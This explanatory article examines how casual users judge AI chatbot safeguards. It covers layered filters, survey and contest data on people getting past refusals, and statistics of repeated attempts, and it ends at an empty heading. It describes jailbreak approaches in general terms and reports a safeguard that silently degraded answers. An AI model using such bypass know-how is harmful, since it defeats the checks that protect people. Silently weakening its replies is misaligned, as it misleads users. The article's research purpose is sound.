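# How ordinary users judge the strength of AI safeguards from casual tests, screenshots and forum threads

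## What are AI safeguards, and what does it mean for one to be strong?

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI system from giving harmful help. They include training a chatbot to decline certain requests, filtering users' messages and the system's replies, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. Developers and specialist testers examine these safeguards with large sets of requests and repeated attempts. Most other people judge them from a request they once tried, a screenshot or a forum thread.

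An invented case shows the usual pattern. A man hears on the radio that chatbots can help people build explosives. He types a one-line request for instructions into the chatbot on his phone and gets a short, polite refusal. He tells a colleague that the product is locked down. That evening the colleague asks a different chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, gets a page of advice, and concludes that its safeguards are for show.

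The first man got a refusal, a reply in which the system declines all or part of a request. The colleague may have found a gap in a safeguard, or may have asked about something the developer never meant to block. Each judged a whole product from one reply on one subject. How accurate such a judgement can be depends on what produced the reply and on what "strong" means.

### The layers behind a reply

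A chatbot's first protection is built into the model. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, explain that developers train a model on the statistical connections in language and then fine-tune it, or train it further for its intended purpose. Fine-tuning is partly meant to stop the model from producing harmful or offensive content. Developers may then add separate guardrails that flag dangerous material.

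Claude Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, has many such additions. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the newest version, Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published two months earlier, describes the cybersecurity filter. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and protections.) The filter works in two stages. First, a probe, or small detector, screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a classifier, here a separate language model that Anthropic has trained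 to identify dangerous exchanges. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

Anthropic adds in a help page for users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. They can also block an answer partway through.

When Fable's safeguards block a request, the system usually sends it to a weaker model instead of simply refusing, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. Blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5. These models have their own safeguards and may also decline. On the claude.ai website, Anthropic adds another layer by putting safety instructions in the system prompt, a standing text the model receives before the user's first message.

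Monitoring continues after a conversation ends. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) also lists later analysis of misuse patterns as one of the model's defences. The company calls the whole arrangement "defense in depth". It expects each layer to fail sometimes and relies on the combination.

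### What the user sees

A Fable user sees the answer or the refusal. After a fallback, the user also sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Users can't see the probe, the classifier, the settings at which they trigger, or any later review of the traffic, so an answer is poor evidence that a request went undetected.

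Users can see that a request was blocked and still misjudge why. In Exploring ChatGPT's *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, a newsletter writer describes asking Fable 5 to summarise Anthropic's public announcement of the model and getting a reply from a weaker model. The writer took this as first-hand experience of a "throttle" on the public model. The request was harmless, but the filters check what the model reads as well as what the user types. The announcement discusses cyberattacks and dangerous viruses at some length, so its text may have triggered the filters.

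Some false alarms of this sort are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. The margin helps against some bypasses, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material. But users notice strictness quickly and can easily mistake it for strength. A product could refuse many innocent questions and still be bypassed by anyone who knew the right wording.

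For its first days, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that limited the model's help with some work on building advanced language models. A user doing such work could have received a weakened answer with no way to tell that it was weakened. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a blog on AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that the company was within its rights to use filters that users can see, but treats the hidden one as the damaging part of the launch. Anthropic reversed course, and its revised system card, dated 11 June, two days after the launch, records that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

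### Two meanings of strength

People who call a safeguard strong may mean that attempts to get past it rarely succeed. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts of a stated kind that succeed. If a tester sends 1,000 plainly worded forbidden requests and the system helps with 20, the rate is 2%. The kind of attempt must be stated because the rate for the same system may be very different for requests on another subject, or for the same requests with a known trick added.

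Others use "strength" to mean worst-case strength, which is how much skill, time and money the best available attack needs. A safeguard is weak in this sense if even one reliable method needs little of all three, however many other attempts fail.

A safeguard can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a tester sends two chatbots, A and B, the same 1,000 forbidden requests in plain words. Most are mild, such as asking for a cruel joke about a real person, and some are dangerous.

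| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that get help | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 50 in 1,000 (5%), all of them mild |
| Best available attack on the dangerous requests | A short text that anyone can copy from a forum | A method that specialists must develop for each subject |
| What the attack needs | No skill, one minute, no money | An expert team, six weeks, $100,000 |

Attempts succeed 50 times as often against B as against A, but B's worst-case strength is far greater, so anyone planning serious harm would choose A. A person who picks one request at random from the list and tries it on both chatbots would probably see two refusals. If only one chatbot complied, it would almost always be B, even though B is harder to break in the worst case.

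The example works only because all of B's lapses involve mild requests. If B also helped with one dangerous request in twenty, at random, then repeating a request would be an easy attack, and B would do badly on both measures.

Developers report on both. Anthropic's system card covers single harmful requests in one chapter and resistance to deliberate circumvention in another. For the most dangerous subjects, its stated goal concerns the worst case. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out every bypass, and aims to make those that remain slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it also charges for certain blocked requests, including those that the biology filter stops before any answer appears. A curious user would hardly notice the charge, but it would add up for someone sending many thousands of requests.

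### What "jailbroken" leaves open

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give what its safeguards should withhold. Grosse and Ebert use the word more broadly, for any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, even an unsuccessful one. That suits their subject, the habits of ordinary users, who may try to get around a refusal without thinking of it as jailbreaking.

Successful jailbreaks differ enormously in what they open up. Anthropic separates minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin or into ambiguous requests, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. The most serious is the universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range. The company has proposed to score each new find on four criteria:

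- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skilled effort and how many retries it needs
- how easily someone else could get hold of it

This is one developer's proposal, drafted with partners, and Anthropic itself notes that the field has no agreed way to describe severity.

The gap had consequences in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic later classed the bypass as minor, saying that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument depends on a comparison with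 other models, which nobody could make knowing only that someone had got past the safeguards.

### Strength varies with subject, effort, product and date

For a single product, both measures vary with the subject of the request, sometimes in ways a layperson would not guess. Fable 5.1 will help any user look for security flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form that machines run, because Anthropic regards that as more often an attacker's technique. Someone who tried only one of these and drew a conclusion about "hacking" in general would be wrong about the other.

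The effort put into a test matters too. The man in the opening example typed one line and stopped. In one internal test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short task and let it restart or go back whenever the system blocked it. These two kinds of test measure different things, even on the same model and subject.

Safeguards also differ between products from the same company. Those on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 are narrower than Fable's, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, most requests to those models are never blocked or switched to a fallback model. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface get no automatic switch to a weaker model unless they set one up, so the same blocked request can get a helpful answer in one place and no answer in another.

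Test results can also go out of date when a developer changes its safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Anthropic justified blocking so broadly on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, but loosened the filter in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 85%, with virology and toxicology still off limits. A student whose question triggered a switch in July could have had a direct answer a month later, but a July screenshot would still be in circulation, with nothing in it to show that it was out of date.

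### Terms for everyday judgement

The two colleagues were doing casual probing, which means testing a safeguard with one or a few improvised attempts, without a plan, repeats or records. Systematic testing uses a fixed set of requests, repeated attempts, a stated level of effort and a rule for judging success.

A folk theory is a non-expert's informal explanation of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, someone may believe that a chatbot scans for forbidden words and therefore expect a politer phrasing to succeed. Folk theories can be partly right. Fable does have filters, but they do more than match words.

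Selection occurs when only some results reach an audience, and those results misrepresent the whole. If 1,000 people try a forbidden request and only the three who got an answer post screenshots, readers of the thread see three successes and none of the 997 refusals.

Calibration is the match between how likely people think something is and how often it happens. A person who expects one plain forbidden request in fifty to succeed is well calibrated about a system with a 2% success rate, and badly calibrated about chatbot A. Calibration applies directly to success rate per attempt, since both the belief and the fact are frequencies. For worst-case strength, we have to compare the effort people think an attack would take with the effort the best attack does take, and a person who has sent a single plain request has not tried the best attack.

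## Who tests chatbot safeguards casually, and what happens when they do?

Most regular chatbot users have probably never tried to get past a refusal, and many have never seen one. The best figures come from Grosse and Ebert, who surveyed British users in June and July 2024.

### How many users meet refusals, and how many push back

The researchers recruited 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of these adults, 1,166 (35.7%) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week. The researchers invited these regular users to complete a longer questionnaire, removed responses that were rushed or failed a quality check, and analysed the remaining 906.

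Of the 834 people who answered a question about whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, 57.9% said this had never happened to them, 22.3% said it had happened once, and 19.8% said several times. Those who had met a refusal were then asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused. Among them, 114 people (13.7% of all 834 respondents) had tried once and 117 (14.0%) had tried several times.

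That means 231 of the 351 users who had met a refusal, or about two-thirds, tried to get round it. Probing was uncommon largely because few users met a refusal. Causation may also run the other way, since people who enjoy testing limits will get more refusals.

The paper gives the share of probers as both "a fourth" and 28%. Both figures describe the same 231 people, who are 25.5% of the full sample of 906 and 27.7% of the 834 who answered. The share among all UK adults must have been much smaller, because only about a third of them used a chatbot every week. Multiplying the two proportions gives roughly one adult in ten, not counting any occasional users who also probed.

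Respondents could give more than one motive, and three were almost equally common: 129 people wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information. Two people wrote in other reasons. One needed a gory scene for a book they were writing, and the other knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking" does. Someone who argues with a mistaken refusal may form an opinion about how easy it is to get past the chatbot's refusals, even without meaning to test a safeguard.

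Men were about twice as likely as women to have probed (168 of 520 men, or 32%, against 60 of 380 women, or 16%). People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots also probed more often. But when the researchers put sex, age, self-rated knowledge and other traits into a single statistical model, none of them reliably predicted who probed, so the survey doesn't explain the difference between men and women.

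All of this is self-reported. People may have forgotten refusals, or preferred not to admit what they had asked for, although the survey was anonymous. Some may have counted events unrelated to safeguards, since 47 people said they had noticed the refusal through an error message. Grosse and Ebert suggest checking such answers against large public collections of real chatbot conversations.

The order of the questions matters more for judging safeguards, because only people who had met a refusal could be asked about probing. Anyone whose first forbidden request got an answer is therefore missing from the count. The colleague in the opening example, who got advice on the first try, would have been recorded as someone who had never probed. The published results also don't include a success rate, so we don't know how many of the 231 got what they wanted.

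Even so, more than half of these regular users had never had a chatbot refuse a request. Nearly half of those who had tested the safeguards had done so only once, and "several times" could mean three or thirty. If most users had a view of how strong the safeguards were, they must have based it on the chatbot's ordinary answers or on what they had heard from others.

### Have the figures changed since 2024?

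No survey seems to have repeated these questions since, and the user population has changed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. It is hard to guess how this growth has affected the rate of probing, because in the UK survey the newest and the longest-standing users both probed more than those in between.

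Products have changed too. If the fallback model answered all of someone's blocked requests to Claude Fable, that person might reasonably say that no chatbot had ever refused them a task.

The newer studies address the subject only indirectly. In the survey stage of *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health support, 13 of 32 users had encountered a refusal when they used a chatbot for something like therapy, coaching or companionship. That is close to the 42% in the UK survey, but the similarity may be chance because the sample is so small and the topic so specific.

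Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used chatbots, 17% said that an AI had shown or told them something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, and 8% said it had happened more than once. These figures measure exposure, whether or not the children were looking for such material. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have paid little attention to how often users meet refusals.

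### People who attack chatbots for fun

Grosse and Ebert counted probers but did not ask how they went about it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) put that question to a very different group in *Summon a demon and bind it*. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, they interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into breaking their rules, most of them in their own time. The researchers began with those most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Participants included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses), an artist, a student and a person who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers also approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to take part.

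The interviews averaged nearly an hour, and the researchers invited participants to attack a model live on a shared screen. They analysed the recordings using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They mostly don't report how many people held each view, because they wanted to describe the activity rather than measure it. Their findings are good evidence of what such people do and why, but they don't show how common any of it is.

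Curiosity and fun were the main motives. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one participant. Many were also worried about harm, and one wanted the public to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive had the technology under control. Some hoped for a job in the field. Others liked the attention, including one whose post was seen by about 100,000 people. Grosse and Ebert's questionnaire didn't list warning the public or getting attention as motives, but both could affect what the rest of us see. A person who wants to prove that safeguards fail has a reason to keep testing until one does, then publish that attempt.

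Participants defined success differently. The professionals looked for ways a model fails, while the hobbyists often wanted to make it obey, and people tended to stop when a reply was good enough for their own purpose. One participant couldn't get a fight scene between two fictional characters, asked for a story about the characters' feelings instead, and found it more entertaining. Another described people who find a prompt that produces something toxic, rerun it many times, get 12 toxic replies in 100, and announce that the model is 12% toxic. The 12% applies only to that prompt, which they chose because it had already worked.

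Outside the professional teams, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. This is far more effort than typing one forbidden question. Most had no system for recording their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should have one. One participant kept a spreadsheet of scores for different models.

One participant, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, couldn't think of a failed attempt. An answer from memory can't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts each success took. But if skilled people did always get through eventually, the safeguards of early 2023 were weak in the worst case. Those safeguards were the first generation on a mass-market chatbot, and Inie and colleagues note that many of the techniques they saw no longer work on the most popular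 models.

These participants were experts by the standards of the time. For evidence on less experienced people, Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants from mixed backgrounds. People with no computing training or special knowledge of language models managed to jailbreak them, though participants who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

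### What public contests recorded

Many more people test safeguards in red-teaming contests, where organisers invite them to attack a system to find its faults. The best known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Contestants attacked eight language models with words instead of code, so anyone could take part, as a community college student pointed out in a Michigan Public report (2023). They had 50 minutes each, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and a choice of 21 tasks.

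The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 contestants and 17,469 conversations, or just under eight per contestant. One of the organising groups had flown in at least 220 student contestants, but the published totals don't separate novices from experienced hackers.

Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they believed they had completed a task. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions (42%), so by the graders' standard, people who thought they had broken a model were wrong more often than right.

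Part of that gap may come from the contest itself, because points and prizes gave contestants a reason to submit doubtful cases, and grading was hard. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by one of the organisers, describes a rehearsal at which the writer couldn't grade several submissions because he or she lacked the right cultural background, and concludes that final grades need more than one judge. People who get a startling reply at home have no judge to check it.

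Results varied widely by task. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of the submissions claiming to show a chatbot getting its maths wrong, but only 20% of those meant to show it excusing human rights violations. The overall 42% acceptance rate therefore combines safeguard failures with ordinary faults such as bad arithmetic. One familiar trick for getting round a model's instructions failed in all 580 attempts, so a contestant who knew only that trick would have left thinking the models were very secure.

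The totals also do not measure how strong any one product was. The data did not identify the company behind each model, according to the summary of the organisers' final report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some companies had entered research models with little safety training, and others systems with extra layers of protection.

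Later projects counted attempts in other ways. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people from groups that face stereotyping each had 45 minutes to draw harmful replies from a model. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses attempts on Crucible, a platform for AI security challenges. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes for getting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks) to do specified harmful things.

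| Project | What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | A conversation | 17,469 | 2,702 | 15% |
| Stereotyping study | An attack, averaging about seven turns | 82 | 52 | 63% |
| Crucible | A single query | about 214,000 | 4,214 | 2% |
| Gray Swan contest | An attempt to break a model | 1,800,000 | 62,000 | 3% |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the models because the tasks and the rules for success differed. A conversation of several turns also gives a person more chances than a single query does. Even within Crucible, the success rate per query ran from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest.

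Crucible's figures also show how much persistence matters. Only about one query in fifty worked, yet users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they attempted. The median user sent 18 queries, and the most active sent 37,698. Some of this traffic was automated, and people who enter a challenge generally expect it to have a solution. A curious user at home may not, and has less reason to continue after the first refusal.

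The DEF CON organisers changed their approach in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the new contest as less flashy, more procedural and less concerned with one-off prompts. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme paid those who showed that OLMo's public documentation needed correcting.

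A single bad reply was often not enough to support a report. In *GRT2 Review*, a contestant named Farley recalls having to argue against the percentages in the model's documentation. Farley added nine more examples and calculated the share of responses that were wrong before resubmitting a report.

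## What can a single attempt show?

Like the DEF CON contestants, people at home have good reason to want more than one reply, because a chatbot may refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later. One reply is some evidence about a safeguard, but weaker than it looks, and a refusal is usually much weaker evidence than a successful bypass.

### Why the same request can get different answers

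A language model produces a reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces are picked. At zero, the software always picks the likeliest piece. The random choices depend on a starting number called the seed. If the first few words of a reply form an apology, a refusal usually follows, but the same request might get an answer with a different seed.

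Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the outcome changes. The experiment used 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections and four small open models, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models have roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larsen sent each request to each model 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds, for a total of 70,080 replies. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

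Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 settings.

Some of those changes were small, such as a flat refusal in one reply and a hedged, partly helpful answer in the next. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that changed outcome fell from 25% to 11%. Counting them as compliance lowered it to 18%. The judge also added some noise. For each of 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature zero, but in nine of those cases the judge gave the replies different labels.

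Larsen also tested how reliable a single reply is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply drawn at random from the 20 matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. A different judge, the larger Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies for this part. One reply matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time with the temperature fixed at zero, and 90.3% of the time at the highest temperature. Users of consumer chatbots generally can't see or change this setting.

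The 92.5% figure describes a single request. It doesn't measure the chance that someone who tries one request will judge the whole product correctly. Frequent refusals also raised the figure considerably. About 83% of Llama's replies were refusals, so a person who guessed "refusal" every time, without sending anything, would have been right most of the time.

The consistency of replies varied by subject. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By that standard, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Requests containing blunt words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get steadier replies, although the link was weak and Larsen treats it as exploratory. If the link holds for larger models, the man in the opening example who asked for instructions for explosives would probably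 have been refused on a second try too.

These results come from models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Larsen ran them without a system prompt or any of the separate filters that a commercial product may have, and used plain requests with no jailbreak. No person checked the AI judges' labels. The 18 to 28% range shows that chance can decide the outcome, but it would be a mistake to apply it to Claude or ChatGPT.

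Some evidence suggests that chance matters in larger commercial models too. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles. They then sent a few of these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused to repeat "History of abortion" all 100 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, and "Skilled worker" not once. Repeating an encyclopedia article isn't dangerous, so these results show more about how strict the model is than how well it protects against harm. They do suggest that chance matters most for requests near the line between what a model allows and what it refuses.

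### How small chances add up

Let p be the success rate per attempt, so that the chance of a refusal is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the chance of two refusals in a row is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n refusals in a row it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other outcome includes at least one success, so:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

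| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts on average will usually look perfect to someone who makes ten attempts, and will probably fail at least once for someone who makes 100. If a million people made one attempt each, about 10,000 would succeed, which is more than enough to fill a forum thread with successful attempts.

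Repeated tests of AI agents follow the same general pattern. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, extra runs of the same scenarios exposed more failures in every model. Many failures appeared within the first few runs, while others required a rarer sequence of events. The formula predicts this if p varies between scenarios.

### What a run of refusals rules out

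Suppose someone makes n attempts and gets n refusals. The success rate could be zero, but it could also be small enough for a lucky safeguard to survive n attempts. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a run became very unlikely, and conventionally draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 refusals in 100 attempts, the upper bound is about 3%. If the true success rate were higher than that, 100 refusals in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

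This rule of three comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happened because they had not yet seen it. They credited the formula to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* with Lippman-Hand in 1983.

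Eypasch and colleagues give the shortcut for more than 30 cases. Casual probing rarely gets that far, so we have to solve the equation exactly:

| Refusals, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

By this standard, one refusal rules out only safeguards that fail more than 95% of the time. Even ten refusals in a row are compatible with a safeguard that fails on one attempt in four.

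The bound is a ceiling, not an estimate. If one user gets 10 refusals in 10 attempts from one chatbot and another gets 100 in 100 from its rival, the ceilings are 26% and 3%. They differ only because the second user tried more often, and the second chatbot may be no safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this reason among others, arguing that using such pessimistic figures to compare risks can lead to inconsistent decisions.

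### Why a success counts for more than a refusal

The rule of three uses only the results of the attempts. Most people also have some idea of how strong a safeguard is likely to be before they try it. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much one reply should change their estimate.

Suppose a safeguard is either weak, failing in 30% of attempts, or strong, failing in 1%, and that a user considers the two equally likely. Imagine 2,000 chatbots, half with each kind of safeguard, and one attempt on each:

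| | Refusals | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strong safeguards | 990 | 10 |
| 1,000 weak safeguards | 700 | 300 |
| Share that are strong | 990 of 1,690 (59%) | 10 of 310 (3%) |

A refusal raises the user's confidence that the safeguard is strong from 50% to about 59%, while a successful attempt lowers it from 50% to about 3%. A refusal is weaker evidence because both kinds of safeguard refuse most of the time, whereas attempts succeed 30 times as often against the weak one.

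Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of "strong" by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, and each success divides them by 30. Ten refusals in a row would bring the user to about 97% confidence. A success on the eleventh attempt would bring it back down to about 52%, almost where it started.

The conclusion also depends on the user's starting belief. A user who was 90% sure the safeguard was strong would become 93% sure after a refusal and 23% sure after a successful attempt. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen the event, because the data alone support few firm conclusions. For a chatbot, useful prior information might include systematic test results or the record of the company's earlier products.

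These percentages assume, among other things, that the safeguard is one of two kinds with known failure rates. If the weak kind failed in only 5% of attempts, a refusal would raise an undecided user's confidence in the safeguard from 50% to 51%, and a success would lower it to 17%. A single success would still count against the safeguard, but much less decisively.

The user must also recognise a success, which the DEF CON graders' verdicts suggest is hard. Suppose a user mistakes one refusal in 20 for a success, perhaps because it contains harmless background information. About 6% of attempts against the strong safeguard would then appear to succeed, compared with 33.5% against the weak one. After an apparent success, the chance that the safeguard is strong would be 15%, about five times as high as it would be if the user made no such mistakes.

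Finally, "strong" in this example describes only the success rate per attempt. Chatbot A, the invented product with the easy bypass, would count as strong by that measure, and a user would never find the bypass through plain requests, however many they made.

### Real attempts are not repeated draws

The formulas treat attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. When a person tests a chatbot, each message may change the chance that the next one succeeds, or repeated attempts may keep producing the same result.

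A chatbot might always answer one in ten of the forbidden requests people could send and always refuse the rest. For a request chosen at random, p is 10%, and the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. That is correct if someone tries ten requests chosen at random from a large collection. If they instead choose one request at random and send it ten times, the chance is only 10%, because the chatbot will either answer it every time or refuse it every time.

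Real models fall between these extremes. In Larsen's experiment, only 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 tries. Larsen estimated that, for a typical pairing in this group, a user would need about two tries to get a full answer. Repeating a request would therefore have worked quickly in a few cases and failed in most, a difference that an average success rate doesn't show.

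The kind of attempt matters too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often draw unsupported conclusions about safety because they compare attack success rates that measure different things or measure the intended thing poorly. Two friends comparing their experiences have the same problem, and they usually have no record of what either of them typed.

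#### Wording

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues showing that paraphrasing a prompt or varying it slightly can substantially change the output across models and tasks. A person who rewrites a refused request and tries again has therefore started a new test, with its own unknown p. An answer to the second version does not show that the first would eventually have worked.

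#### Subject and product

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories. The researchers studied a milder kind of safeguard than those against weapons or hacking, namely whether a product corrects a false claim, declines to discuss it or encourages it. They scripted questions for a "casually curious" person who might have seen a meme or a news item and wanted to know more, with between 5 and 15 questions on each of nine theories. Five of the theories were old, such as the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and four were about events then in the news.

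In late 2024 they put these questions to two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Perplexity and two versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Perplexity most consistently countered false claims with facts and pointed to reliable sources. Gemini answered 36 questions with a stock refusal to discuss elections and politics. Grok's "Fun Mode" often gave the conspiracy theory and the established account equal weight, made jokes and sent the user to conspiracist websites.

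The subject also made a large difference. Most of the chatbots firmly rejected the theories about 11 September and Barack Obama's birth certificate, but all of them entertained a range of possibilities about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Two users of the same chatbot could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether it had any protection against conspiracy theories if one asked only about Kennedy and the other only about Obama.

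Responses could differ even between questions about the same conspiracy theory. Grok's Fun Mode otherwise readily presented both sides, but it did not when asked about false claims of Israeli involvement in the September 11 attacks. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies apply safeguards much more carefully to some subjects than to others, and especially try to keep their products from appearing racist.

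The researchers inferred that conclusion from the replies, because they had no access to the safeguards themselves. They also mention another possible explanation for the Kennedy results, which is that some questions about the assassination remain open, so a less definite answer may be partly justified. The article doesn't mention repeating any question, so chance may account for some differences on individual questions. The broad contrasts are more reliable because they are based on many replies.

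Leading questions, such as why the CIA killed Kennedy, made little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones. This is consistent with the finding that paraphrases can change an answer, because changes in opposite directions may largely cancel out in an average over many questions, while a casual user sees only the individual reply.

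Later models also differ sharply from each other. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 18 leading models identical prompts about biological research and found that their refusal rates differed by up to 94.5 percentage points. It attributes most of the gap to how one provider deployed its models, and much less to the models themselves.

*RefusalBench* also warns against treating a high refusal rate as a measure of safety. Nine of the 18 models sometimes gave partial help with requests that could serve either research or harm, which a simple count of refusals misses. Few casual users could judge whether that help would be dangerous.

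#### Account history

A chatbot's replies may draw on earlier messages or stored memories. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore started a new chat for each conspiracy theory, cleared earlier history and opened a fresh account for Grok, which is connected to the social network X. Most people testing a chatbot at home don't take these precautions. If a nurse and a teenager type the same question about drug doses into accounts they have used for months, they may be running different tests because their accounts hold different histories.

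#### Silent updates

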